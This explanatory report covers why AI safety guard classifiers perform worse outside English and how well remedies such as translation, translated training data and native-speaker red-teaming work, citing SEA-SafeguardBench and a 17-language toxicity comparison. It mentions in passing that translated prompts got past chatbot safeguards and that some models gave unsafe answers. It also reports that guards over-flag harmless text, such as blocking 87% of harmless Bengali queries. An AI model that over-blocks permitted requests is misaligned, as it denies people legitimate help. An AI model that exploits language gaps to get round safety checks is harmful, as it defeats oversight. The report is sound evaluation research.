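# Closing the language gap in AI safety classifiers: translation, synthetic training data and native-speaker red-teaming

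## What guard models do and why they fail in some languages

A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's prompt or an AI system's response as safe or harmful. Companies that run chatbots run one alongside the large language model (LLM) that writes the answers, so they can change the filter without retraining the chatbot. Most guard models are themselves language models, and most of their labelled training examples are in English. Their accuracy usually falls in other languages, and this drop is called the language gap. Developers have tried three remedies: translating each message into English before classifying it, training the guard model on translated or machine-written examples in many languages, and paying native speakers to look for failures.

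### Where a guard model sits and what its threshold does

An input guard classifies the user's message before the chatbot answers, and an output guard classifies the answer before the user reads it. An application can use the input guard's classification to allow the message, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it for review, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on an input guard for 46 languages.

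Ambiguous requests are usually harder for a guard model to classify than obviously harmful ones. For example, a criminal and a security team may ask about malware in nearly the same words. The guard gives each text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harm, where the guard labels harmful text safe (a false negative), but increases over-flagging, where it labels harmless text harmful (a false positive). HaloGuard uses a separate threshold for each category of harm, so that it can err towards blocking in the most dangerous ones.

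The usual measures are all calculated from four counts. Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 messages in English and 1,000 in another language at the same threshold, and 100 in each set are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful, labelled safe (missed harm) | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged (over-flagging) | 45 | 18 |
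| Harmless, labelled safe | 855 | 882 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. It is 0.67 in English (90 of 135) and 0.77 in the other language (60 of 78). Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, which is 0.90 in English and 0.60 in the other language. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.77 in English and 0.67 in the other language. The share of correct labels is only slightly lower in the other language, 94.2% compared with 94.5%, although the guard misses four times as many harmful messages.

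These figures all depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves, also covers every threshold, but it varies with the share of harmful items. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.10 on the sets above and about 0.50 on a set that was half harmful. If AUC is as high in another language as in English but the error rates differ, a new threshold may be enough, though no threshold will help if AUC is close to 0.5.

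### How large the gap is now

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that harmful requests could get past a leading model's safeguards when translated into low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data to train on (described in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). The strongest chat models no longer show such a clear weakness. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, compares 14 of them on English prompts and on a four-language set that includes the English ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set than on English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 lower. Because English makes up a quarter of the four-language set, the drop in the other three languages is about a third larger than these figures.

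The safety gap between English and other languages is sometimes small or even reversed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial chat models in ten languages and found that 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multi-language exercise with human annotators, found that safeguards outside English tend to lag only slightly.

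Those results concern chat models refusing requests. A guard has to run on every message, so operators prefer small, fast models, and the language gap persists in small models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards that check an AI agent's actions. They found that when only the language of the user's request changed, some small guards missed more attacks, mid-sized ones tended to flag too many harmless actions, and the performance of frontier models barely changed.

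### Weak comprehension of the language

Sabadin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether guards classify text by its meaning. They tested Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard in eleven languages on hateful statements containing no slurs or explicit insults, and on harmless look-alikes such as replies that quote hate to condemn it. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the cases. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard's developers trained it in 17.

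In nine of the languages, average AUC was 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both the 8-billion-parameter version and PolyGuard. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard scored only 0.59, up from 0.55, and in Hindi written in Latin letters both sizes scored 0.54. PolyGuard did no better, scoring 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, although both are among its 17 languages. Native speakers did well on these cases, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on harmful and on harmless items) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

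Poor comprehension can cause both false alarms and misses, even in a widely spoken language such as Arabic. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any other language except Hindi. The test covers hate-speech moderation, while these guards are built to judge requests to a chatbot. All three authors also have ties to a company that develops harm-detection software. But the comparison between languages uses the same guard and task.

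### Missing local knowledge

A model may understand every word of a message and still lack the knowledge needed to see why it is harmful. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. One example they give is IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark whose categories include regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Neither category is in the list of harms for Llama Guard, a widely used family of guard models.

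The test set in *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts that Bangla speakers wrote from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Six chat models responded appropriately to 54% of these, compared with 68% to 83% for prompts from the other sources, most of which derive from English datasets. The same models assigned the right severity label to only 9% of the locally written prompts, but this figure overstates the problem because most of those prompts carry the highest severity label, which the models seldom gave to any prompt.

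Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 perfectly translated prompts whose difficulty for chat models differed most between languages. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts depended on American slurs or institutions. The sample is too small to show how much of the gap is cultural. Measuring that would require paired English and local-language results, which SEA-SafeguardBench provides for Southeast Asia.

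### Scores that mean different things in different languages

A score of 0.8 may carry a different risk of error in Tamil than in English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models that return a probability for each possible answer, on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to content safety. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. Setting a new threshold for Tamil restored the 95%, but the models could then decide only 60% of the Tamil items, compared with 85% in English, so some of the loss was due to poorer comprehension.

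The right threshold can differ widely between languages. For commands to a voice assistant, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that the threshold needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. Safety classifiers have the same problem. One multilingual toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless French text a score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese text 0.83. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the French hate speech and 25% of the Portuguese.

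Training data can cause failures in some languages. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but no matching harmless text, so non-Latin script alone raised its harm score. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

Poor calibration is the easiest cause to fix. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) reports that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough, provided they come from the traffic the system will receive. When the examples came from a benchmark's official development set instead, a guarantee meant to hold for 90% of texts held for only 80% in Moroccan Arabic. The operator must also know which language each message is in, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) warns that automatic language identification is fragile for low-resource languages and for messages that mix languages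 (code-switching).

### Mixed languages and scripts

Many people write their language in Latin letters or switch into English mid-sentence. Kabir and colleagues prepared each prompt in three forms: Bangla script, romanised Bangla, and Bangla with around 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. They measured how much harm three guard models missed.

| Missed harm (%) | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanised |
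|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

Replacing words made little difference, but changing the script roughly doubled the harmful content missed by the two guards that had performed best. Software produced the romanised and code-switched versions and nobody checked them by hand, so real users' spelling could be easier or harder for the guards to classify.

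*IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for English and ten Indian languages, reports a much smaller problem. The guard's F1 on prompts is 0.891 in English and averages 0.879 in the other ten languages, a gap of about one point. The two evaluations use different prompts and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but a buyer who read only the developers' figure would not expect the guard to miss six in ten harmful romanised prompts.

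More varied training data seems to help. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on Bangla script alone, and its average F1 over four severity labels was 87 on that script and 39 on romanised text. Training on all three forms raised the romanised figure to 84. The test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, and most of the safe ones are customer complaints built from templates, so scores on real traffic would probably be lower.

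### Three remedies

Translate-then-classify means translating each incoming text into English and running an English classifier on the translation. One guard can therefore serve every language, and improvements to it apply to all of them. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, consider the approach competitive because English detectors are the most mature. They also list its weaknesses: translation errors affect the classification, dialect and code-switched text are affected most, and a translator can introduce or obscure toxic content. Translation also cannot supply local knowledge that the English classifier lacks.

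Another remedy is to train the guard on examples in other languages. These can be translated data, which developers make by machine-translating labelled English safety examples, or synthetic data, which a language model writes or labels instead of a person. After its early failure, the HaloGuard team translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic. This was hardest for languages with little data. Translation models refused to translate some of the harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% per language and more in low-resource ones. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked the translations rejected 29 of 30 that manual review found accurate, and the team turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

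Red-teaming means probing a system to find inputs on which it fails. Native speakers can do this in their own dialect and spelling, with references that a translator wouldn't think to add. Developers still have to turn the findings into training data, new thresholds or tests, and the coverage is limited by who takes part. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, a related effort that collected 12,000 native-written prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, though about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

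The choice between translating messages (translate-test) and translating training data (translate-train) is older than guard models. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) found that translate-test did substantially better than the field had assumed once they used a stronger translator and reduced the mismatch between the original English the classifier learned from and the translated English it had to classify. The best approach still depended on the task. *T3L* (2023) also found that neither approach was better in general. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, translate-train was more accurate than translate-test for German but less accurate for Greek.

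### What a fair test of a remedy needs

A fair test uses native-written text, which native speakers compose in their own language instead of translating it from English. Du and colleagues tested their 25 models on human and LLM translations of the same items. Average accuracy was higher on the LLM translations in all 23 comparisons, and on Tamil reading comprehension the gap with English shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. A guard trained and tested on machine translations will therefore tend to look better than it is. Translated tests also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 prompts from MultiJail, a common set of translated harmful requests, and the checkers found problems in 11%. One prompt had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which a guard would be right to label safe.

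Evaluations of guard models need to report both harmful content that was missed and harmless content that was flagged. In romanised Hindi, all three guards that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged fewer harmless cases and missed more hate than in any other language. Measuring over-flagging alone would therefore make Hindi speakers appear the best treated. Measuring only missed attacks would hide the opposite problem. Mustafa and Wu cite a filter that blocks statistically unusual text to defend against attacks, but it also blocked 87% of harmless Bengali queries. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review, seven did not assess over-flagging.

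Evaluators also have to report results separately for each language, with enough test cases in each to tell a real difference from chance. Mustafa and Wu tested WildGuard, a guard model built on English data, on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and on Tamil, which people in the same city use on the same platforms. They report an F1 of 78.89 on Singlish and 2.32 on Tamil. The average, about 41, is far from the model's score on either language.

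## SEA-SafeguardBench: how much of the gap is language and how much is culture

A guard model can fail because it misreads the language or because it lacks local knowledge, and translating the prompt into English can fix only the first problem. Evaluators can separate the two by testing a guard on the same local request in English and in the local language. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2026), Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues did this for seven Southeast Asian countries.

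### Three kinds of prompt

SEA-SafeguardBench contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 chatbot responses, for a total of 21,640 samples in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Tamil represents Singapore. Native speakers studying at universities in the region wrote, edited and labelled the samples after passing a trial round.

The general prompts come from three English safety datasets, 200 from each. Google's translation system translated them, and native speakers edited every translation to make it sound natural. The editors could also make the wording ruder, to bring it closer to what real users write. These prompts cover topics that are much the same everywhere, so when a classifier does worse on them in another language than in English, the cause is mostly language.

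The in-the-wild prompts are the only part of the benchmark that native speakers wrote. These speakers chose 1,338 cultural topics from their own countries, such as festivals, laws and public figures, and wrote harmless and harmful prompts on these topics in English and in their own language.

The content-generation prompts are based on 120 things that people should not do in these countries. Templates turned each one into requests for instructions, for content encouraging it, or for content presenting it as acceptable. One prompt asks for a blog post arguing that people in Indonesia should introduce non-halal food into largely Muslim communities. GPT-4o wrote an English response to each prompt, and human translators translated both into the local language. After filtering, 215 pairs per country remained.

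### Sensitive prompts

Four annotators labelled each content-generation pair. They disagreed over cases such as criticism of the Thai royal family, which some Thais consider acceptable and others do not. The researchers therefore added a third label, "sensitive", for text that might upset or conflict with a group without hurting anyone. One example in the guidelines is a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the government. Items with no clear majority also received this label. The final labels for the content-generation prompts were 52% sensitive, 25% safe and 22% harmful.

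The annotators agreed only modestly, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For prompts, alpha was 0.45 with all three labels and 0.71 when the researchers reduced the labels to safe and harmful. For responses, it was 0.34 with three labels and 0.47 with two. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, so one annotator seldom called a text safe when another called it harmful.

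Existing guards can only label text as safe or harmful, so SEA-SafeguardBench counts sensitive prompts as safe, because the chatbot can still answer them with care, and counts sensitive responses as harmful. Both choices are defensible, but they have a large effect on the scores.

### The drop from English

Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial moderation services, all from 2025 or earlier. The models were either dedicated guards or general LLMs instructed to classify. The main measure is AUPRC, scaled from 0 to 100. Average scores were lower in the local languages than in English by 5.7 points for general prompts, 6.1 for in-the-wild prompts and 5.4 for content-generation prompts. For responses, the average drop was 5.7 points on the general set and 5.8 on content generation.

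Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. Across all 24 systems, the average AUPRC on general prompts was about 88 in English, 85 in Vietnamese, 81 in Tamil and 77 in Burmese. Some systems failed almost completely in Burmese. OpenAI's moderation service scored 88.0 in English but 58.3 in Burmese, which is about what random scoring would give, since 58% of the general prompts are harmful. At its normal threshold, it flagged nothing in Burmese.

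Guards also failed by flagging harmless prompts. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 flagged 9% of the harmless general prompts in English and 45% in Tamil. Its 8-billion-parameter predecessor, Llama Guard 3, flagged 12% in English and 11% in Tamil, so a newer guard is not necessarily a safer choice for a low-resource language.

On general prompts, the dedicated guards' scores fell by an average of 6.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the general LLMs. Several of the LLMs are much larger than any of the guards, which probably explains part of the difference.

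### What a perfect translation could recover

Each local-language prompt has an English version that a person wrote or checked. A guard's score on the English versions therefore estimates how well translate-then-classify could work with a near-perfect translator.

| Prompts | Share harmful | English | Local languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 93.9 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| In-the-wild | 50% | 97.3 | 95.7 | 1.6 |
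| Content generation | 22% | 56.7 | 47.4 | 9.3 |
| Content generation, without sensitive prompts | 47% | 89.9 | 78.4 | 11.5 |

On general prompts, perfect translation would recover 3.5 points on average, with gains of 1.8 points in Vietnamese and 8.2 in Burmese. Machine translation tends to be weakest for low-resource languages such as Burmese, so actual machine translation would recover less than this in the languages that need it most.

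Translation could raise the guard's score on content-generation prompts by 9.3 points, from 47.4 to only 56.7. A better translator could not raise it further, because 56.7 is the guard's score when the prompts are already in English. The paper's country-by-country figures average 45.1 rather than 47.4, which would make the gain 11.6 points.

An operator who translates prompts into English can also switch to a different English classifier, but this would not help much here. On content-generation prompts, the best English score of any system was 67.9, from Llama 3.3 70B, and the best score in the local languages was 65.3, from Gemma 3 27B.

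Three of the 24 systems scored higher on the local prompts than on the English versions, so the English score is not a strict upper limit either. One was the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which scored 55.7 on the local prompts and 52.2 on the English ones. Translating prompts into English could make such a system's results worse.

### Why the English score is so low

The fall in AUPRC from 93.9 on general prompts to 56.7 on content generation can't be attributed entirely to missing cultural knowledge, because AUPRC also depends on the share of harmful prompts. Guessing would score about 58 on the general prompts and 22 on the content-generation prompts.

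A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a guard's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. Its AUC is then 0.92 whatever the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Its AUPRC would be about 94 on the general prompts, similar to Llama Guard 3's, but would average about 77 with the shares of harmful prompts in the seven content-generation sets. The change in mix alone could therefore explain around 17 of the 37 points.

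The Myanmar set has an especially large effect on Llama Guard 3's English average, which would be 64.3 without it instead of 56.7. Only 16 of the set's 430 prompts are harmful, eight in each language. The model scored 10.9 on the English half, compared with 80.1 for Thailand, and both scores count equally in the average.

Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the sensitive prompts. Without them, Llama Guard 3's English score rises to 89.9, not far below its score on general prompts. The guard can thus usually tell clearly harmful cultural requests from clearly safe ones in English, but it has trouble telling harmful requests from sensitive ones. Local annotators also disagree on that distinction, so some of the shortfall may be impossible for any guard to eliminate.

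The results without sensitive prompts matter for the choice of remedy, although Tasawong and colleagues regard them as having little practical relevance because handling sensitive cases is central to cultural safety. On the clear-cut cases that remain, language accounts for a loss of 11.5 points, compared with 4 points for moving from general to cultural topics in English. Translation could therefore help considerably if an operator only wants to block plainly harmful requests, but it would help much less if the operator also needs to separate the harmful from the merely offensive.

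The in-the-wild results support this reading. Llama Guard 3 scored 97.3 on those prompts in English, although they are full of local names and places. Mentioning a Thai festival or a Vietnamese politician has little effect on a guard's classification when the intent is obvious.

### Errors that a new threshold could fix

A guard can have a high AUPRC and still perform poorly at its default setting. On the in-the-wild prompts about Thailand, Llama Guard 3 had an English AUPRC of 93.0 but an F1 of 48.7. Because it raised almost no false alarms, that F1 means it caught roughly a third of the harmful prompts. One missed prompt asked for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival does not disturb flights, which the annotators considered harmful misinformation.

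The usual threshold for these guards is 0.5. On SEA-SafeguardBench, F1 for Llama Guard 3 and the larger ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, so an operator could catch many more harmful prompts by lowering the threshold. This would not work for Gemma 3, which gave such extreme scores that moving the threshold hardly changed its results. It also tended to flag too much.

All three models the researchers examined also gave extreme scores to most of the sensitive items, rating them clearly safe or clearly harmful. An ideal guard would give these items a middle score, so that the operator could send them for review or ask the chatbot to answer carefully.

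The paper also examines how Llama Guard 3 judges a prompt and its response together. When both were harmful, the model labelled both safe in 25% of cases. When a safe prompt had a harmful response, it was wrong more than 99% of the time. This second figure is largely a product of the scoring rule, which counts "sensitive" prompts as safe and "sensitive" responses as harmful. By the paper's counts, annotators called both the prompt and the response sensitive in 830 of the 866 pairs in this group.

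Guards also use the prompt as a shortcut when they classify the response. With the prompt hidden, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer safe answers to harmful requests (1% instead of 4%) but missed more harmful ones (26% instead of 16%). If a guard misreads a Burmese prompt, it may therefore also classify the answer less accurately.

### Telling the model which country it is in

An instruction may be enough to make a model use relevant knowledge it already has. The researchers told three general LLMs which country each content-generation prompt concerned and asked them to consider its cultural norms. AUPRC on prompts changed as follows.

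| Model | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION v4 (27 billion parameters) | +3.5 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | −1.5 |

Only SEA-LION improved. Its developers had trained it on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, though not on safety examples. With the instruction, its score rose to 68.9 in English and 72.0 in the local languages, so translating the prompts into English would have lowered its score by about three points. This result comes from a single model, and the test supplied the correct country every time. A real system would have to infer the country, which is difficult when people in several countries speak the language, as with Malay or Tamil.

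Training a guard on regional material has not removed the problem so far. The 8-billion-parameter model in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) scores 61.2 in English and 59.0 in the local languages on the same prompts, so the difference between languages is small, but the English score is still low.

### Do translated tests create the gap?

Two of the benchmark's three sets are translations, as are most multilingual safety tests. Clumsy or unusual wording in the translations could cause a model to make errors it would not make on real users' messages, so part of the gap could be an artefact of the test.

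Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this question, although they tested chatbots rather than safety classifiers. They gave 61 chatbot configurations the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of the ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses. In a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe labels matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

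To find out where failures came from, they adapted a model from educational testing, where examiners have to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the chatbot's general safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the difficulty the language adds across all prompts. The last term, τ, is the extra difficulty of a specific prompt in a specific language. α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

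Automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a bad translation should show up there because it affects one prompt in one language. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations had a similarly weak correlation with τ. Most of the variation in τ was specific to individual prompts, and language and type of harm together explained just 8%.

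Severe mistranslations did matter in a few cases. In Bengali, 57% of the responses to the mistranslated hot-wiring prompt were counted as unsafe. Another Bengali translation changed illegal drugs to medicine. Such errors make a chatbot look less safe than it is, and checking the most extreme results by hand would catch many of them.

The 22 configurations that were least safe in English are another argument against the idea that translated prompts are simply harder for models to handle safely. This reversal varied by developer. Besides the Grok configurations, it appeared in all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the language does not explain this difference, because it appeared in only 2.2% of the Grok responses that the researchers audited. The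 researchers also found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a different translated benchmark.

One weakness of this argument is that translation can also make a harmful request sound milder, so a model that refuses it more often in Bengali may look safer than it is. The low correlation with translation quality suggests this is uncommon, but both benchmarks were originally in English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only native-written prompts with matching versions across languages would settle the question.

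Other models show the usual pattern of more unsafe answers outside English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 to 375 machine-translated prompts in five other languages. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked them. Some of the 35 may be labelling errors, because that guard's AUPRC on responses in SEA-SafeguardBench was 82.8 in English but 65.4 in Tagalog, one of Gaikwad's five languages.

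A good enough judge can assess answers in the local language without distorting the results. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how unevenly the downsides of safety training fall across languages, repeated its judgements after translating every response into English. Its measure of those downsides changed by at most 0.07, and by almost nothing on average. Differences in the quality of the translated prompts were also far too small to explain the differences between languages.

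Translated tests can also understate the gap. They inherit the harms of their English source, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out, so they leave out offences that depend on local institutions, platforms or laws. Du and colleagues also found that models tend to be more accurate on LLM translations than on human ones.

The in-the-wild prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench come close to the test that Zhang and colleagues ask for. Native speakers wrote both versions of each prompt, although they may have written one and translated it into the other. The gap on these prompts was 6.1 points, slightly more than the 5.7 on the edited translations. It should have been smaller if awkward translation were the main cause.

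## Translating first: a comparison in 17 languages

The English scores in SEA-SafeguardBench estimate the benefit of near-perfect translation, but operators have to rely on machine translation, which can lose slang and insults. Some translation models also refuse to translate harmful text. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translating first still helps despite these problems. It studied toxic comments in 17 languages, using small classifiers that anyone can download.

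### How the comparison worked

The researchers collected ten public datasets and accepted only text that people had written and labelled, so none of the test items were translations. The datasets range from 500 texts in Hebrew to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese. The Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish comments come from one collection, and the Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu ones from another.

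The comparison included five translators for translate-then-classify. Four were general language models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a version of that Llama model with extra training in translation. The fifth was NLLB, a dedicated translation model. The alternative was to run a classifier directly on the original text.

A direct classifier's performance depends on its training data. One trained on French social-media posts will probably do well on other posts from the same source, but less well on French video comments. Bell and colleagues therefore separated classifiers trained on another part of the dataset used for testing (matching data) from those trained on something else (unfamiliar data). Few languages have labelled data that match an operator's traffic, so the comparison on unfamiliar data is closer to what most operators face.

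### Thirteen wins out of sixteen, and three out of seven

The table gives the AUC of the best pipeline of each type. It orders the languages by the number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. The researchers used this count as a rough measure of a language's resources.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Translated | Direct, unfamiliar data | Direct, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
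| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.99 | – | 0.88 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.42 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | – |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | – |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | – |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.85 | 0.64 | – |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.79 | 0.69 | – |
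| Italian | 219.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Translation beat the best direct classifier on unfamiliar data in 13 of 16 languages. Against classifiers trained on matching data, it won in only three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish). It lost by no more than 0.01 in French, Italian and Spanish, and the matching data gave a clear advantage only in Russian.

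Bell and colleagues picked the best pipeline for each language by its score on the test itself. This favoured translation, which had up to 20 combinations of translator and classifier to choose from, while no language had more than three direct classifiers for unfamiliar data. An operator with no labelled examples could not choose a pipeline this way. When the researchers used the same English-capable classifier for every language and chose only the translator, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra choice does not explain most of the wins.

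GPT-4o was the translator in the best pipeline for nine languages. NLLB was not in the best pipeline for any language.

### Scores worse than guessing

Four of the 13 wins, those in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean very little because both approaches had an AUC below 0.5. Both ranked harmless comments above toxic ones more often than the reverse, so an operator could not use either. The same was true in Hindi and Hebrew.

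Without those six languages, translation did better in nine of the remaining ten and worse only in Arabic, raising AUC by about 0.1 on average. That is a higher share than 13 of 16, but the least-resourced language among the ten is Thai.

Chance can't explain the low scores in the five Indian languages, because each has more than 5,000 comments. The comments all come from the same dataset, which suggests a problem with the data. For example, the labels may be reversed, or they may mark something that the classifiers never learned to detect. If they are reversed, an AUC of 0.38 should be 0.62, and translating first could turn out to be worse in some of the comparisons in these languages where it now looks better.

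### Why translation helps most in well-resourced languages

To find out what makes translation worthwhile, Bell and colleagues compared the same two classifiers throughout, an English one applied to translations and a 102-language one applied to the originals. With all four translators they tried, translation gave a larger benefit in languages with more web text. The benefit was also larger where an automatic estimate of translation quality was higher.

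The likely reason is that an English classifier can only detect harm that is still present in the translation, and translators make more mistakes in low-resource languages, especially with slang and informal spelling. Translation then helps least in the languages where operators need it most, and the researchers warn that it can widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.

This study is weak evidence for that pattern, though. The comparison with web text covers twelve languages, and the six with the least text are also the six where both approaches scored below 0.5. Among the other six, the best pipelines' gains do not rise steadily with the amount of web text: 0.10 in Thai, 0.21 in Ukrainian, −0.03 in Arabic, 0.10 in Portuguese, 0.15 in German and 0.09 in Russian.

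Amharic, which is not among the twelve, contradicts the pattern. It has the least web text of the 17 languages but the highest score, 0.99, with the small Llama model as translator. A score that high is probably due partly to the dataset, perhaps because its toxic comments share a few obvious words, so operators shouldn't expect it on other Amharic text.

### Beating a language-model judge

Bell and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 as a judge of the comments. They measured accuracy rather than AUC because the judge returned only a label, and AUC needs a score. In six of the seven low-resource languages, the small English classifier working on translations was more accurate than the judge, even when the judge was given the same translations. The judge was also more accurate on translations than on the original text in six of the seven.

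This result need not conflict with the finding that translation helps least in low-resource languages, because the two compare translation with different alternatives. One is about how much translation improves on a small multilingual classifier, and the other is about how often it beats a general language model that may barely understand the original text. Even a poor translation that loses much of the harm in a text can preserve more of it than such a model would detect in the original.

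Translating first has also been tested in fact-checking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model judged 18% of Romanian claims correctly when it had the right evidence. Translating the claims into English raised this to 51%, still far below the 80% it scored on English claims. A Qwen model that was better at Romanian without translation improved only from 34% to 43%.

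The result against the judge should also be read with some caution because accuracy depends on the mix of comments. A classifier that labels nearly everything harmless will be accurate whenever most comments are harmless. The seven languages with the least web text are Amharic and the six with AUCs below 0.5, and in those six the English classifier probably did not beat the judge by telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

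### How much harm has to survive translation

An operator can work out when translating first is worthwhile from how often the translation preserves a message's harmful meaning and how well a direct classifier performs on the original text. As a hypothetical example, suppose an English classifier catches 90% of harmful messages when the translation preserves the harmful meaning, but only 20% when it doesn't. A direct classifier catches 60% of the same messages in the original language.

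Let s be the share of harmful messages whose harm survives translation. The recall of translate-then-classify is then

0.90 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s) = 0.20 + 0.70 × s

Translate-then-classify beats the direct classifier's 0.60 only if s is greater than 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 57%. If 80% of harmful messages survive translation, it catches 76% of all harmful messages and is clearly better. If only half survive, it catches 55%, and the operator should run the direct classifier instead.

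The same steps give a general formula. Translation catches more harm when

s > (direct recall − damaged recall) ÷ (intact recall − damaged recall)

The break-even point rises quickly as the direct classifier improves. With the other two invented figures unchanged, it moves as follows.

| Direct recall | Share of harmful messages that must survive |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 29% |
| 0.60 | 57% |
| 0.80 | 86% |
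| 0.90 | 100% |

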